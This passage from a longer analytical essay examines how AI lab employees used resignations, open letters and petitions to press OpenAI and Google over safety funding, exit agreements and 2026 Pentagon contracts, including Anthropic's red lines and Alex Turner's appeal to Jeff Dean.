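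The Decoder concluded from Leike's account that OpenAI had apparently not kept its promise on computing. The publication described the promise as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, not a fifth of what it had later. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, the team's allocation would have fallen to 2.5% of the total after three years. The promise would therefore have taken up the largest share of OpenAI's computing power in the first year, when Leike's team was complaining of shortages.

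OpenAI did commit computing power to other researchers it wanted, such as Noam Brown. His work on reasoning could improve the models that OpenAI sold, while the superalignment team worked mainly on problems that future systems might cause. OpenAI was short of chips, so giving the team more meant delaying other work.

Leike had an excellent outside option and soon joined Anthropic to do similar work. But OpenAI could lose him more easily than his reputation suggested, as Google could with Gebru. Sutskever should have had more leverage, but he said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and he is not publicly known to have asked for anything in return for staying.

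Safety researchers at OpenAI also left separately. William Saunders, who worked on superalignment, resigned in February 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. If they and the superalignment team's leaders had threatened to quit together unless the team got its computing power, OpenAI would have had to weigh providing it against losing all of them, and might still have refused.

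Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had much more to do on safety. He and Brockman followed with a longer reply, which the blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI* "seemed to say exactly nothing new". Later in May, the company formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors and announced the same day that it had begun training its next frontier model, according to VentureBeat. The committee gave directors a formal role in safety decisions, but OpenAI did not restore the superalignment team.

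### The exit agreements

The departures drew attention to the agreement OpenAI asked employees to sign when they left. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that it forbade former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, she wrote that anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

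An engineer who left after three years of a four-year, $2 million grant would normally keep $1.5 million of equity. Under OpenAI's terms, she risked losing it if she publicly explained why she had left. The 2018 resignations at Google had worked largely because people told reporters their reasons, which could have cost departing OpenAI staff most of what they had earned.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He believed that he was giving up shares worth 85% of his family's net worth.

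The day after Piper's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity and bore Altman's signature. He may not have read everything he signed, but other senior executives had signed the exit paperwork.

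Within days, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo therefore appears to have kept his shares.

OpenAI gave way on the exit agreements much faster than it had responded to Leike's complaints about computing. Publicity was one reason, since a threat to take back earned pay was easy to explain and hard to defend. The terms also affected everyone who owned shares, including engineers with no opinion about superalignment. And if OpenAI had really never cancelled anyone's equity, the concession cost it no money, though it lost an effective way to keep former employees quiet.

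### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and eight of the thirteen had left their labs. The four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously, so Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

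The signers argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. Confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because those laws mainly cover illegal acts and many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with anyone's vested pay.
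2. To set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns publicly as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

They wanted to make it less risky for employees to speak out, which might make later demands on safety easier. They did not ask for more computing power or for a delay to any particular model. OpenAI had already granted much of the first request by dropping its exit terms. The other requests would have required more of companies, because managers would no longer control which confidential warnings reached regulators or the public.

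Only four current OpenAI employees signed in June 2024, compared with 747 in November 2023. The November signers were supporting a chief executive who was likely to return, and they had Microsoft's offer if he did not. The June signers feared retaliation, had no comparable offer, and did not threaten to leave. Many more of their colleagues may have agreed with them, but OpenAI could not easily tell how many.

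### What happened to them later

The best-known people involved did well after leaving OpenAI. By May 2026, Sutskever had founded a start-up and still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion. Murati, who resigned in September 2024, had also founded a start-up.

The staff who had brought Altman back did very well if they kept their shares. OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in late 2023 to $852 billion by May 2026, although later share issues would have diluted their holdings. The company became a for-profit business during that period.

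Twelve former employees challenged that conversion in April 2025 by filing a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees. The old exit agreements would have made such a statement very risky for anyone with OpenAI shares. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. A jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026).

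## Open letters across rival labs in 2026

Two open letters in 2026 each drew hundreds of signers from competing AI companies, compared with thirteen signers for the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. In February, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to join a rival, Anthropic, in refusing to let the Pentagon use AI for two purposes. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon while the staff were still collecting signatures. In July, more than 1,100 people from several leading labs asked the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development. The request required nothing of OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies endorsed it.

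### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out two uses, its red lines: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with terms allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

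On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By the court's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

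Amodei refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then told the Pentagon to apply the label and bar its contractors from working with the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Anthropic was in much the same position as a talented employee whose boss can hire somebody else. The Pentagon valued Claude but had an alternative. It could also make refusing cost Anthropic far more than its contract, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that the label might lead customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department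 of War*.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two different laws to label it a supply chain risk. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she set aside one of the designations. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20,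 when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would agree, because it had reversed panel rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Hegseth was threatening Anthropic, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Staff at both companies published a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", in which they accused the government of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They hoped their leaders would "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

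In Horn and Wolinsky's terms, the labs were like interchangeable workers and the Pentagon like their employer. A lab that refused alone would deny the Pentagon little, but the labs could deny it a great deal by refusing together. The plan was weak because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to work with the Pentagon that same week. If xAI's model alone gave the Pentagon 70% of the value it could get from all the labs, the other labs could deny it only 30%, even if they all refused.

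The letter had nearly 50 signers at OpenAI and 175 at Google in early reports, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. On February 27, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total at more than 200. Around the same time, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By February 28, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed, according to mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The total was nearly 900 by March 10, when Fortune (2026) also reported that employees of both companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The highest reported figure is almost 1,000, which TechRadar's *Hundreds of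 Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* gives for some point after the Pentagon applied the label.

These numbers are impressive for a letter that was a few days old, but small compared with the labs' workforces. The 93 OpenAI employees who signed were about 2% of the roughly 4,000 people the company employed in 2025. In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

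When Engadget counted the signers, about half had given their names. The reports that counted signatures did not break them down by seniority, so it is unclear how many signers were stars. The number of stars matters more than the total because a company might lose more from the departure of one star researcher than from the departure of 93 engineers. If each engineer cost $1 million to replace, losing all 93 would cost the company $93 million.

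### What OpenAI signed

On February 27, the day of the deadline, Altman told his employees that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. That afternoon he told a staff meeting that a deal with the Pentagon was taking shape. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that OpenAI struck the deal hours after Trump's order against Anthropic.

OpenAI published parts of the contract the next day. It had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. But it also claimed three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation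 or Pentagon policy required human control. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but left open how much constrained monitoring the Pentagon could do.

OpenAI argued that its protections were nevertheless stronger than Anthropic's had been, because it did not rely on the contract alone. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons themselves. OpenAI would also control the software that screens requests, and its engineers with security clearances would work with the Pentagon. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude, as Judge Lin's order confirms. But the published terms do not make clear who would prevail if OpenAI's software blocked a request that the Pentagon considered lawful.

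Many of the critics thought OpenAI had undercut a competitor that was being punished for its principles. Some started a campaign to get people to switch from ChatGPT to Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store (Fortune, 2026). People attacked the deal in chalk on the pavement outside OpenAI's offices. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI research scientist, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Some of his colleagues wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and report back to concerned staff (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

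On Monday, March 2, three days after the deal, Altman wrote to staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the agreement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI announced new terms the same day:

- The Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.
- That ban would cover personal data bought from companies, such as phone location records. Anthropic had reportedly sought similar protection.
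- The National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use the models without a new agreement.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, said the revised contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon was significantly better on surveillance but did nothing about autonomous weapons. The word "intentionally" in the revision also leaves room for surveillance that the Pentagon could describe as incidental. As of March 3, the two sides had reportedly not signed the revision, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

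Altman gave his staff no larger role in such decisions. He told them at a meeting that day that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but said, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics and consumer hardware, resigned on March 7 over the company's Pentagon deal. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her main complaint was about governance. She said OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", according to The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*. She had been there for 16 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics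 chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026), so if her shares were vesting evenly over the usual four years, she gave up two-thirds of them.

### How much of the change was due to staff

OpenAI made the deal despite the staff letter. Altman knew about the objections on February 27 and restated the red lines himself, but still went ahead. Kalinowski's resignation could not have led to the new terms, because she left five days after OpenAI announced them.

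Employees probably influenced what happened in between. Fortune suggested that some of Altman's many posts that weekend were meant to calm his own staff, and he sent them his apology in a memo. But customers were leaving and lawyers were publicly criticizing the contract at the same time, so the employees' influence is hard to isolate. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*, Altman himself sought the extra protections, so the pressure probably influenced OpenAI rather than the Pentagon.

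The signers' two red lines were surveillance and autonomous weapons, but OpenAI tightened its terms only on surveillance. American customers had a more personal reason to worry about surveillance than about weapons, because some of them had told ChatGPT a lot about themselves. That suggests customers mattered at least as much as staff. Another possible explanation is that a ban on mass domestic surveillance would have changed little, since, according to OpenAI, the Pentagon already considered it illegal. OpenAI also said that running its models only in the cloud already ruled out fully autonomous weapons.

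Refusing outright would have cost OpenAI much more than new wording. Its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. If a fifth of that was profit, turning down a deal of the same size would cost $40 million, as much as losing 40 engineers who each cost $1 million to replace. But OpenAI had just seen what the government did to Anthropic. If it feared losing $1 billion in the same way, 1,000 such engineers would have had to leave to match that loss, and fewer people than that had signed the letter at both companies combined. Ten stars whose departures would cost $100 million each could have threatened the same loss, if the losses added up, but none is publicly known to have done so.

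Staff who objected to the deal had a good outside option in Anthropic. But unlike Microsoft in 2023, Anthropic had not offered to hire everyone, and the signers had expressed a hope without saying they intended to leave. Most likely, staff pressure helped to get better wording on surveillance, along with pressure from customers and outside critics, but was never strong enough to make OpenAI refuse the contract.

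### The July letter on slowing down

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 people working at companies that build frontier AI models published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Many of them were far more senior than any known signer of the February letter at OpenAI. The signers included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta's AI unit, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter had 1,224 signers a day later and 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026) listed Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki among them.

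The signers thought there was a real risk that, if labs used AI to automate AI research, capabilities would advance faster than anyone could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that work. They did not ask the government to slow anything down yet, and they neither sought concessions from employers nor made any threats.

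Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signers acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. To see why this is a prisoner's dilemma, suppose two labs each earn 10 if both slow down and 6 if both race. If only one races, it earns 12 and the other earns 2. Each lab earns more by racing whatever its rival does (12 instead of 10, or 6 instead of 2), so both race and earn 6, although both would prefer 10. A government that could check and enforce a slowdown would let each earn 10.

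This is close to Wright's idea that organised workers can help owners solve a collective action problem. It also explains why employers welcomed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and calls it the most important open letter in years. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

In February the labs had a similar problem, because a lab that refused the Pentagon alone would lose business to one that accepted. The signers could hardly ask the government to enforce a joint refusal, since it was the customer they wanted the labs to refuse. They could only ask their leaders to trust each other, and the arrangement collapsed within days.

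More people signed the July letter on its first day than are known to have signed the February letter in total. The July letter was open to staff at more companies, and it was also much safer to sign, because an engineer who added her name below her chief executive's was not defying her employer. It is therefore good evidence that many researchers are concerned about automated AI research, but weak evidence that they would oppose their employers over it.

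Altman told reporters on July 29 that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, but his account of the conversation did not commit the government to anything. The government had already shown that it could hold back individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. The article suggested that this might be why the signers had chosen careful and slightly vague wording. An international system for pacing every lab would be much harder to build than a restriction on one American company's product.

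### What a letter can and cannot do

An open letter is primarily useful to the people who might sign it. An engineer who dislikes a contract often can't tell whether ten or a thousand of her colleagues agree. She can learn this from a public count of signatures, which may persuade her to do something riskier. But her managers can see the count too, and when 93 people out of about 4,000 sign, executives learn that the great majority did not, even if some of those people agreed but were afraid or busy.

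Having many signers also protects each one. If an engineer costs $500,000 to replace, a company can dismiss one critic fairly cheaply, but replacing all 666 people who had signed by February 28 would have cost $333 million. Anonymous signatures add protection but can weaken the signers' bargaining power. If half the names are hidden, an employer can't tell whether they include the people it would most hate to lose, and it may assume that they don't.

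Staff can use open letters to tell outsiders things that companies would prefer to keep vague. Staff at Google and OpenAI set out the two red lines before OpenAI published its contract, so reporters and customers could compare the contract with those lines. They also made it harder to dismiss Anthropic's position as one company's quirk.

None of this makes the signers harder to replace and, as with Maven, signatures alone reveal little about who would leave. Kalinowski's resignation was far more convincing evidence of her views, but she could resign only once, and OpenAI employed her to work on robotics rather than on the models it was selling to the Pentagon. A letter also gives staff no right to see a contract or enforce it. Some OpenAI employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole agreement because they could not tell from the published excerpts whether the company had kept its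 word.

### Should staff influence defence policy?

Many people think it would be wrong for AI companies' employees to have more leverage over military contracts, because the armed forces answer to an elected president and Congress, and nobody elected a few hundred engineers in California. Attorney General Todd Blanche made the constitutional argument, saying that authority over military operations belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News. Altman made a similar point about executives, saying it was bad for society when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked whoever was in power.

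The practical version is that a commander needs to know software will work during an operation. After the US military captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, a Pentagon official wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. He said this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Anthropic cannot switch off a model the Pentagon is already running, but the appeals court noted that the company shapes how each new version behaves. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential technology.

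The usual reply is that the staff wanted to decide what their own companies would sell, not what the military does. Thayer accepted that a company may decline the government's business, and Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and he said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. The signers did not claim a say over particular operations either, so Altman's warning to his staff missed their main point. People who build a model may also know better than a general how often it makes mistakes. A use can also be lawful merely because Congress has not yet thought about it, as with the large-scale analysis of location data that anyone can buy.

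This reply is convincing when one company refuses, because the government can go elsewhere. It is weaker when every capable lab refuses the same use, as the February signers wanted, because the government could not buy it from anyone and private employees would in effect have a veto. That veto would have covered only two uses, which Anthropic's terms had ruled out all along, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret security clearance while those limits were in force. The veto also would not have been final, since Hegseth believed he could use the Defense Production Act to override it. Congress could also settle the matter openly by forbidding the two uses or requiring companies to allow them.

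## Google's 2026 Pentagon contract and the appeal to Jeff Dean

In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work under terms that allowed "any lawful use". Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He did not expect a protest by ordinary engineers to succeed, so he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whom he thought the company could not afford to lose. Dean publicly backed Anthropic against the Pentagon, but he is not known to have threatened to resign over Google's contract.

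### One person instead of a hundred engineers

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says his campaign began in January, when federal agents shot and killed two people during the government's immigration crackdown. Google sold cloud services used by the agencies responsible, and at first he only wanted Google to stop selling to them. Google had already ignored a large petition, and he ruled out sit-ins, strikes and mass resignations because he judged that "Google would not care about 100 random research engineers quitting". He thought ten people who were hard to replace might be enough, then decided that one might be enough.

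Replacing 100 engineers at $500,000 each would have cost Google $50 million. Its Pentagon contract, which was the same size as OpenAI's, might have made it $40 million in profit, so on those figures 100 resignations could have been enough. Turner's judgment makes sense only if Google had more at stake than that one contract. He thought it did, and in a memo to senior colleagues he pointed to Google's other government business and to the antitrust cases in which the government could hurt it.

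Dean was Google's 30th employee and co-led the Gemini project. He had publicly condemned one of the killings, as Turner noted in a shorter version of his account for the AI newsletter Transformer. On February 9 Turner asked him how to get Google out of the immigration contracts. Dean suggested writing to Sundar Pichai, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud. None of them replied. Turner then asked Dean to lunch, and to his surprise Dean accepted.

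### The petition and the court brief

The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in late February gave Turner a more urgent aim. On February 26 he urged colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel to "stand strong with Anthropic", and more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organising in its large channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately about a petition. About 250 people signed it within a day or two.

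In their appeal, Google employees asked Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed two red lines: the use of Gemini for surveillance of American citizens and its use for autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Early press reports, such as Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*, counted more than 100 signers. Many signers also opposed warrantless surveillance of people in other countries, but they left this out to improve their chances. Turner later regretted making that concession before anyone had asked for one.

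Turner also looked for allies outside Google, at a Paris conference held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, chairs the association's steering committee. He said from the stage that the association would probably poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic if there was time, but it never did. By Turner's account, its interim director said at different times that the association needed longer to draft a statement and that Anthropic had made one itself. The office of Yoshua Bengio, another prominent scientist at the conference, told Turner that Bengio would not make a statement either.

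On March 9, the day Anthropic sued, Dean also joined more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI in filing an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders offer a court their views on a case. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The non-profit Protect Democracy organised the brief. Turner says he was responsible for 8 of the 18 signatures from DeepMind and had approached Dean about signing. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company, because the government could make the same threat to Google in any later negotiation. Microsoft filed one, but Google did not.

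The brief seems to have had some effect on the Pentagon. On March 18 the New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018. A former official said that the brief had added to their concerns, and that some people in the administration feared Google would agree to wide use of its AI and then back out. Turner's conclusion that his campaign made the Pentagon warier is plausible, but the evidence for the brief's effect comes from one anonymous source, and the Pentagon still signed with Google about six weeks later. The brief may even have made the final terms worse from its signers' point of view, since a customer who fears that a supplier will back out has good reason to deny it any say over how the product is used.

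### A counter-offer for Dean to take to Pichai

Turner hoped to hold Dean to the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, which Dean had signed in 2018. Its signers said they would "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. The 5,218 signers included Hassabis and Google DeepMind as an organisation. Turner reasoned that Dean had therefore already agreed, in effect, to leave if Google accepted "any lawful use" terms.

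He also thought about what would happen if the threat worked. If Dean told Pichai he could not stay, Pichai might ask what it would take to keep him. Asking for "a better contract" would probably get Dean one that only looked better. So Turner took vacation days to write a 25-page proposal with two standards for any government customer that uses force:

- **Human control.** Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. Missile defence and logistics would still be allowed.
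- **No untargeted profiling.** Google's AI would not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already under investigation.

A seven-person panel, appointed by the chief scientist and including two members from Google Cloud, would advise on contracts. The panel could delay a deal by at most ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but the company's AI staff would learn of any override in a yearly report. If Congress passed substantial laws on these uses, the panel and the chief scientist could retire the standards. Turner included some provisions for Google to negotiate away, such as a right to appeal to the board of its parent company, Alphabet. A legal expert on military AI told him the proposal was "actually pretty good".

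The panel would have taken less control from managers than a veto, but Turner acknowledged that it depended entirely on the chief scientist, who had to want it and then choose its members. Over lunch on March 17, Turner suggested that Dean head the panel, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not said what else they discussed.

On April 1 he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Neither answered at first, but one later referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that he would not hear back for months. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. By then he knew of a Pentagon memo that gave AI contractors until July 8 to accept "any lawful use" terms, so a review lasting months might well finish too late. The senior staff never gave him their assessment.

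### What Google signed

News of the contract broke on April 28. Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, describes the main terms. The Pentagon can use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for weapons that select targets without adequate human control. But Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Reuters could not verify these terms. The deal amended a $200 million contract under which the Pentagon was already using Gemini on unclassified systems, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

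"Should not" expresses an expectation and creates no duty that Google could enforce. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had assessed OpenAI's revised contract, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have won a contractual guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google had not. He also thought Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Neither contract is public in full, so the comparison could change. On the available evidence, though, Google accepted weaker limits than OpenAI, two months after OpenAI's deal caused an outcry.

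The day before the news broke, more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that on classified systems harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* (a reprint of a Washington Post story). Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google cannot monitor what happens on them. The demand was much broader than the two red lines in the petition to Dean, because it would also have ruled out harmless classified work. Turner signed the letter although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

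A Google spokesman said the company still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. He called it responsible to provide "API access to our commercial models", meaning that customers send requests to a model instead of receiving a copy of it. With ordinary API access, a supplier can screen those requests. Turner guesses that the military's version runs on isolated government machines and sends nothing back to Google, so Google couldn't screen them. He has no inside knowledge, but his guess fits how classified networks normally work.

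### What is known about Dean's part

Much of the story comes from Turner alone, and he warns readers that they cannot check how he describes private conversations.

| Claim | Evidence | How solid it is |
|---|---|---|
| Staff asked Dean to stop a deal without red lines | The petition, which the New York Times reported | Documented; the figure of 250 is Turner's |
| Dean supported Anthropic | His signature on the court brief | Documented |
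| The brief made Pentagon officials warier of Google | A former official, quoted anonymously | Reported, by one source |
| Dean did not take up the review panel | Turner's account of their lunch | One participant's word |
| Dean never threatened to leave over the contract | Its weak terms, and his staying on | Turner's inference |
| Dean could have stopped the deal | His importance to Gemini | Turner's judgment, untested |

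Turner believes that Dean never threatened to leave, mainly because the contract would otherwise contain at least some binding limits. This assumes that a threat from Dean would have worked, which nobody knows. The contract would look the same if Dean had made a threat and Pichai had either persuaded him to stay or risked losing him. Turner also agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed terms. A successful threat was therefore more likely to lead to no contract than to a stricter one.

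Dean's later conduct is better evidence. He was still at Google in July, when Turner published his essay, so if he had promised to resign once Google signed, he had backed down by then. He may still have objected privately without threatening to resign. Neither Dean nor Hassabis is publicly known to have responded to the essay.

It is also debatable whether the pledge obliged Dean to leave. Turner argues that Google was building AI for a military that wants autonomous weapons, and had given up its ability to prevent its AI from being used in them. A signer who stayed could reply that Gemini is a general-purpose product and that the contract discourages the use he had pledged to oppose. One DeepMind researcher who disliked the deal told Nolan that today's models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone. He was more worried about the precedent for later systems. Turner thinks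 a signer who stays should at least explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, or say he no longer holds to it.

On August 5 Dean announced that he was leaving after 27 years to found a company, Discovery Loop, with three other senior Google researchers. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information connected the departure with the Pentagon. The timing suggests other reasons, since the idea for the company had come together only weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company the team could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest (Fortune, 2026). Such decisions could include refusing military work, but he is not known to have said so.

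The departure does support Turner's view of how much Dean was worth to Google. Pichai held several meetings to try to keep him and his co-founders, according to a Wired interview that Turner quotes. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the day's news, a loss of more than $50 billion for a company worth well over $1 trillion. Investors were also reacting to Hassabis stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive the same day. But even if Dean's exit caused only a hundredth of the fall, it cost shareholders more than $500 million, over twice the maximum value of the Pentagon contract.

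Dean also left on good terms. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai told staff that the company would be a founding investor in Discovery Loop and would keep working with its founders on research. If Dean had resigned in protest in April, Google might have lost that cooperation too, and his reasons would have been widely reported.

### One star or several

Turner had sounded out several other senior employees, who signalled that they would take a firm stand with Pichai if Dean did. But he designed the plan so that Dean alone would be enough. If it depended on several people, he wrote, Pichai could offer some of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. Once a few had accepted, the rest would doubt that leaving could achieve anything, and they would stay too.

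The arithmetic supports him when the group is small. Suppose the contract is worth $350 million to Google, counting the retaliation it avoids by signing, and five researchers threaten to leave together if it signs. Each departure would cost Google $100 million. If Google believes them, it should refuse the contract, because signing would put $500 million at risk. But if it pays two of them $15 million each to stay, the other three can threaten a loss of only $300 million. Google can then sign and come out $20 million ahead, even if all three leave. The $30 million in private payments lets it avoid a demand about company policy that would have cost $350 million to meet.

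Google cannot split a single person in this way, but it needs to persuade only him. He may also be tired, loyal to old colleagues or unconvinced, and then the plan fails, as Turner's did. Suppose each person involved independently has an even chance of carrying out the threat. A plan that needs one irreplaceable person then works half the time, while one that needs four people out of five works only 19% of the time. But if ten people join and any four are enough, the plan works 83% of the time, and Google would have to keep seven of them to defeat it.

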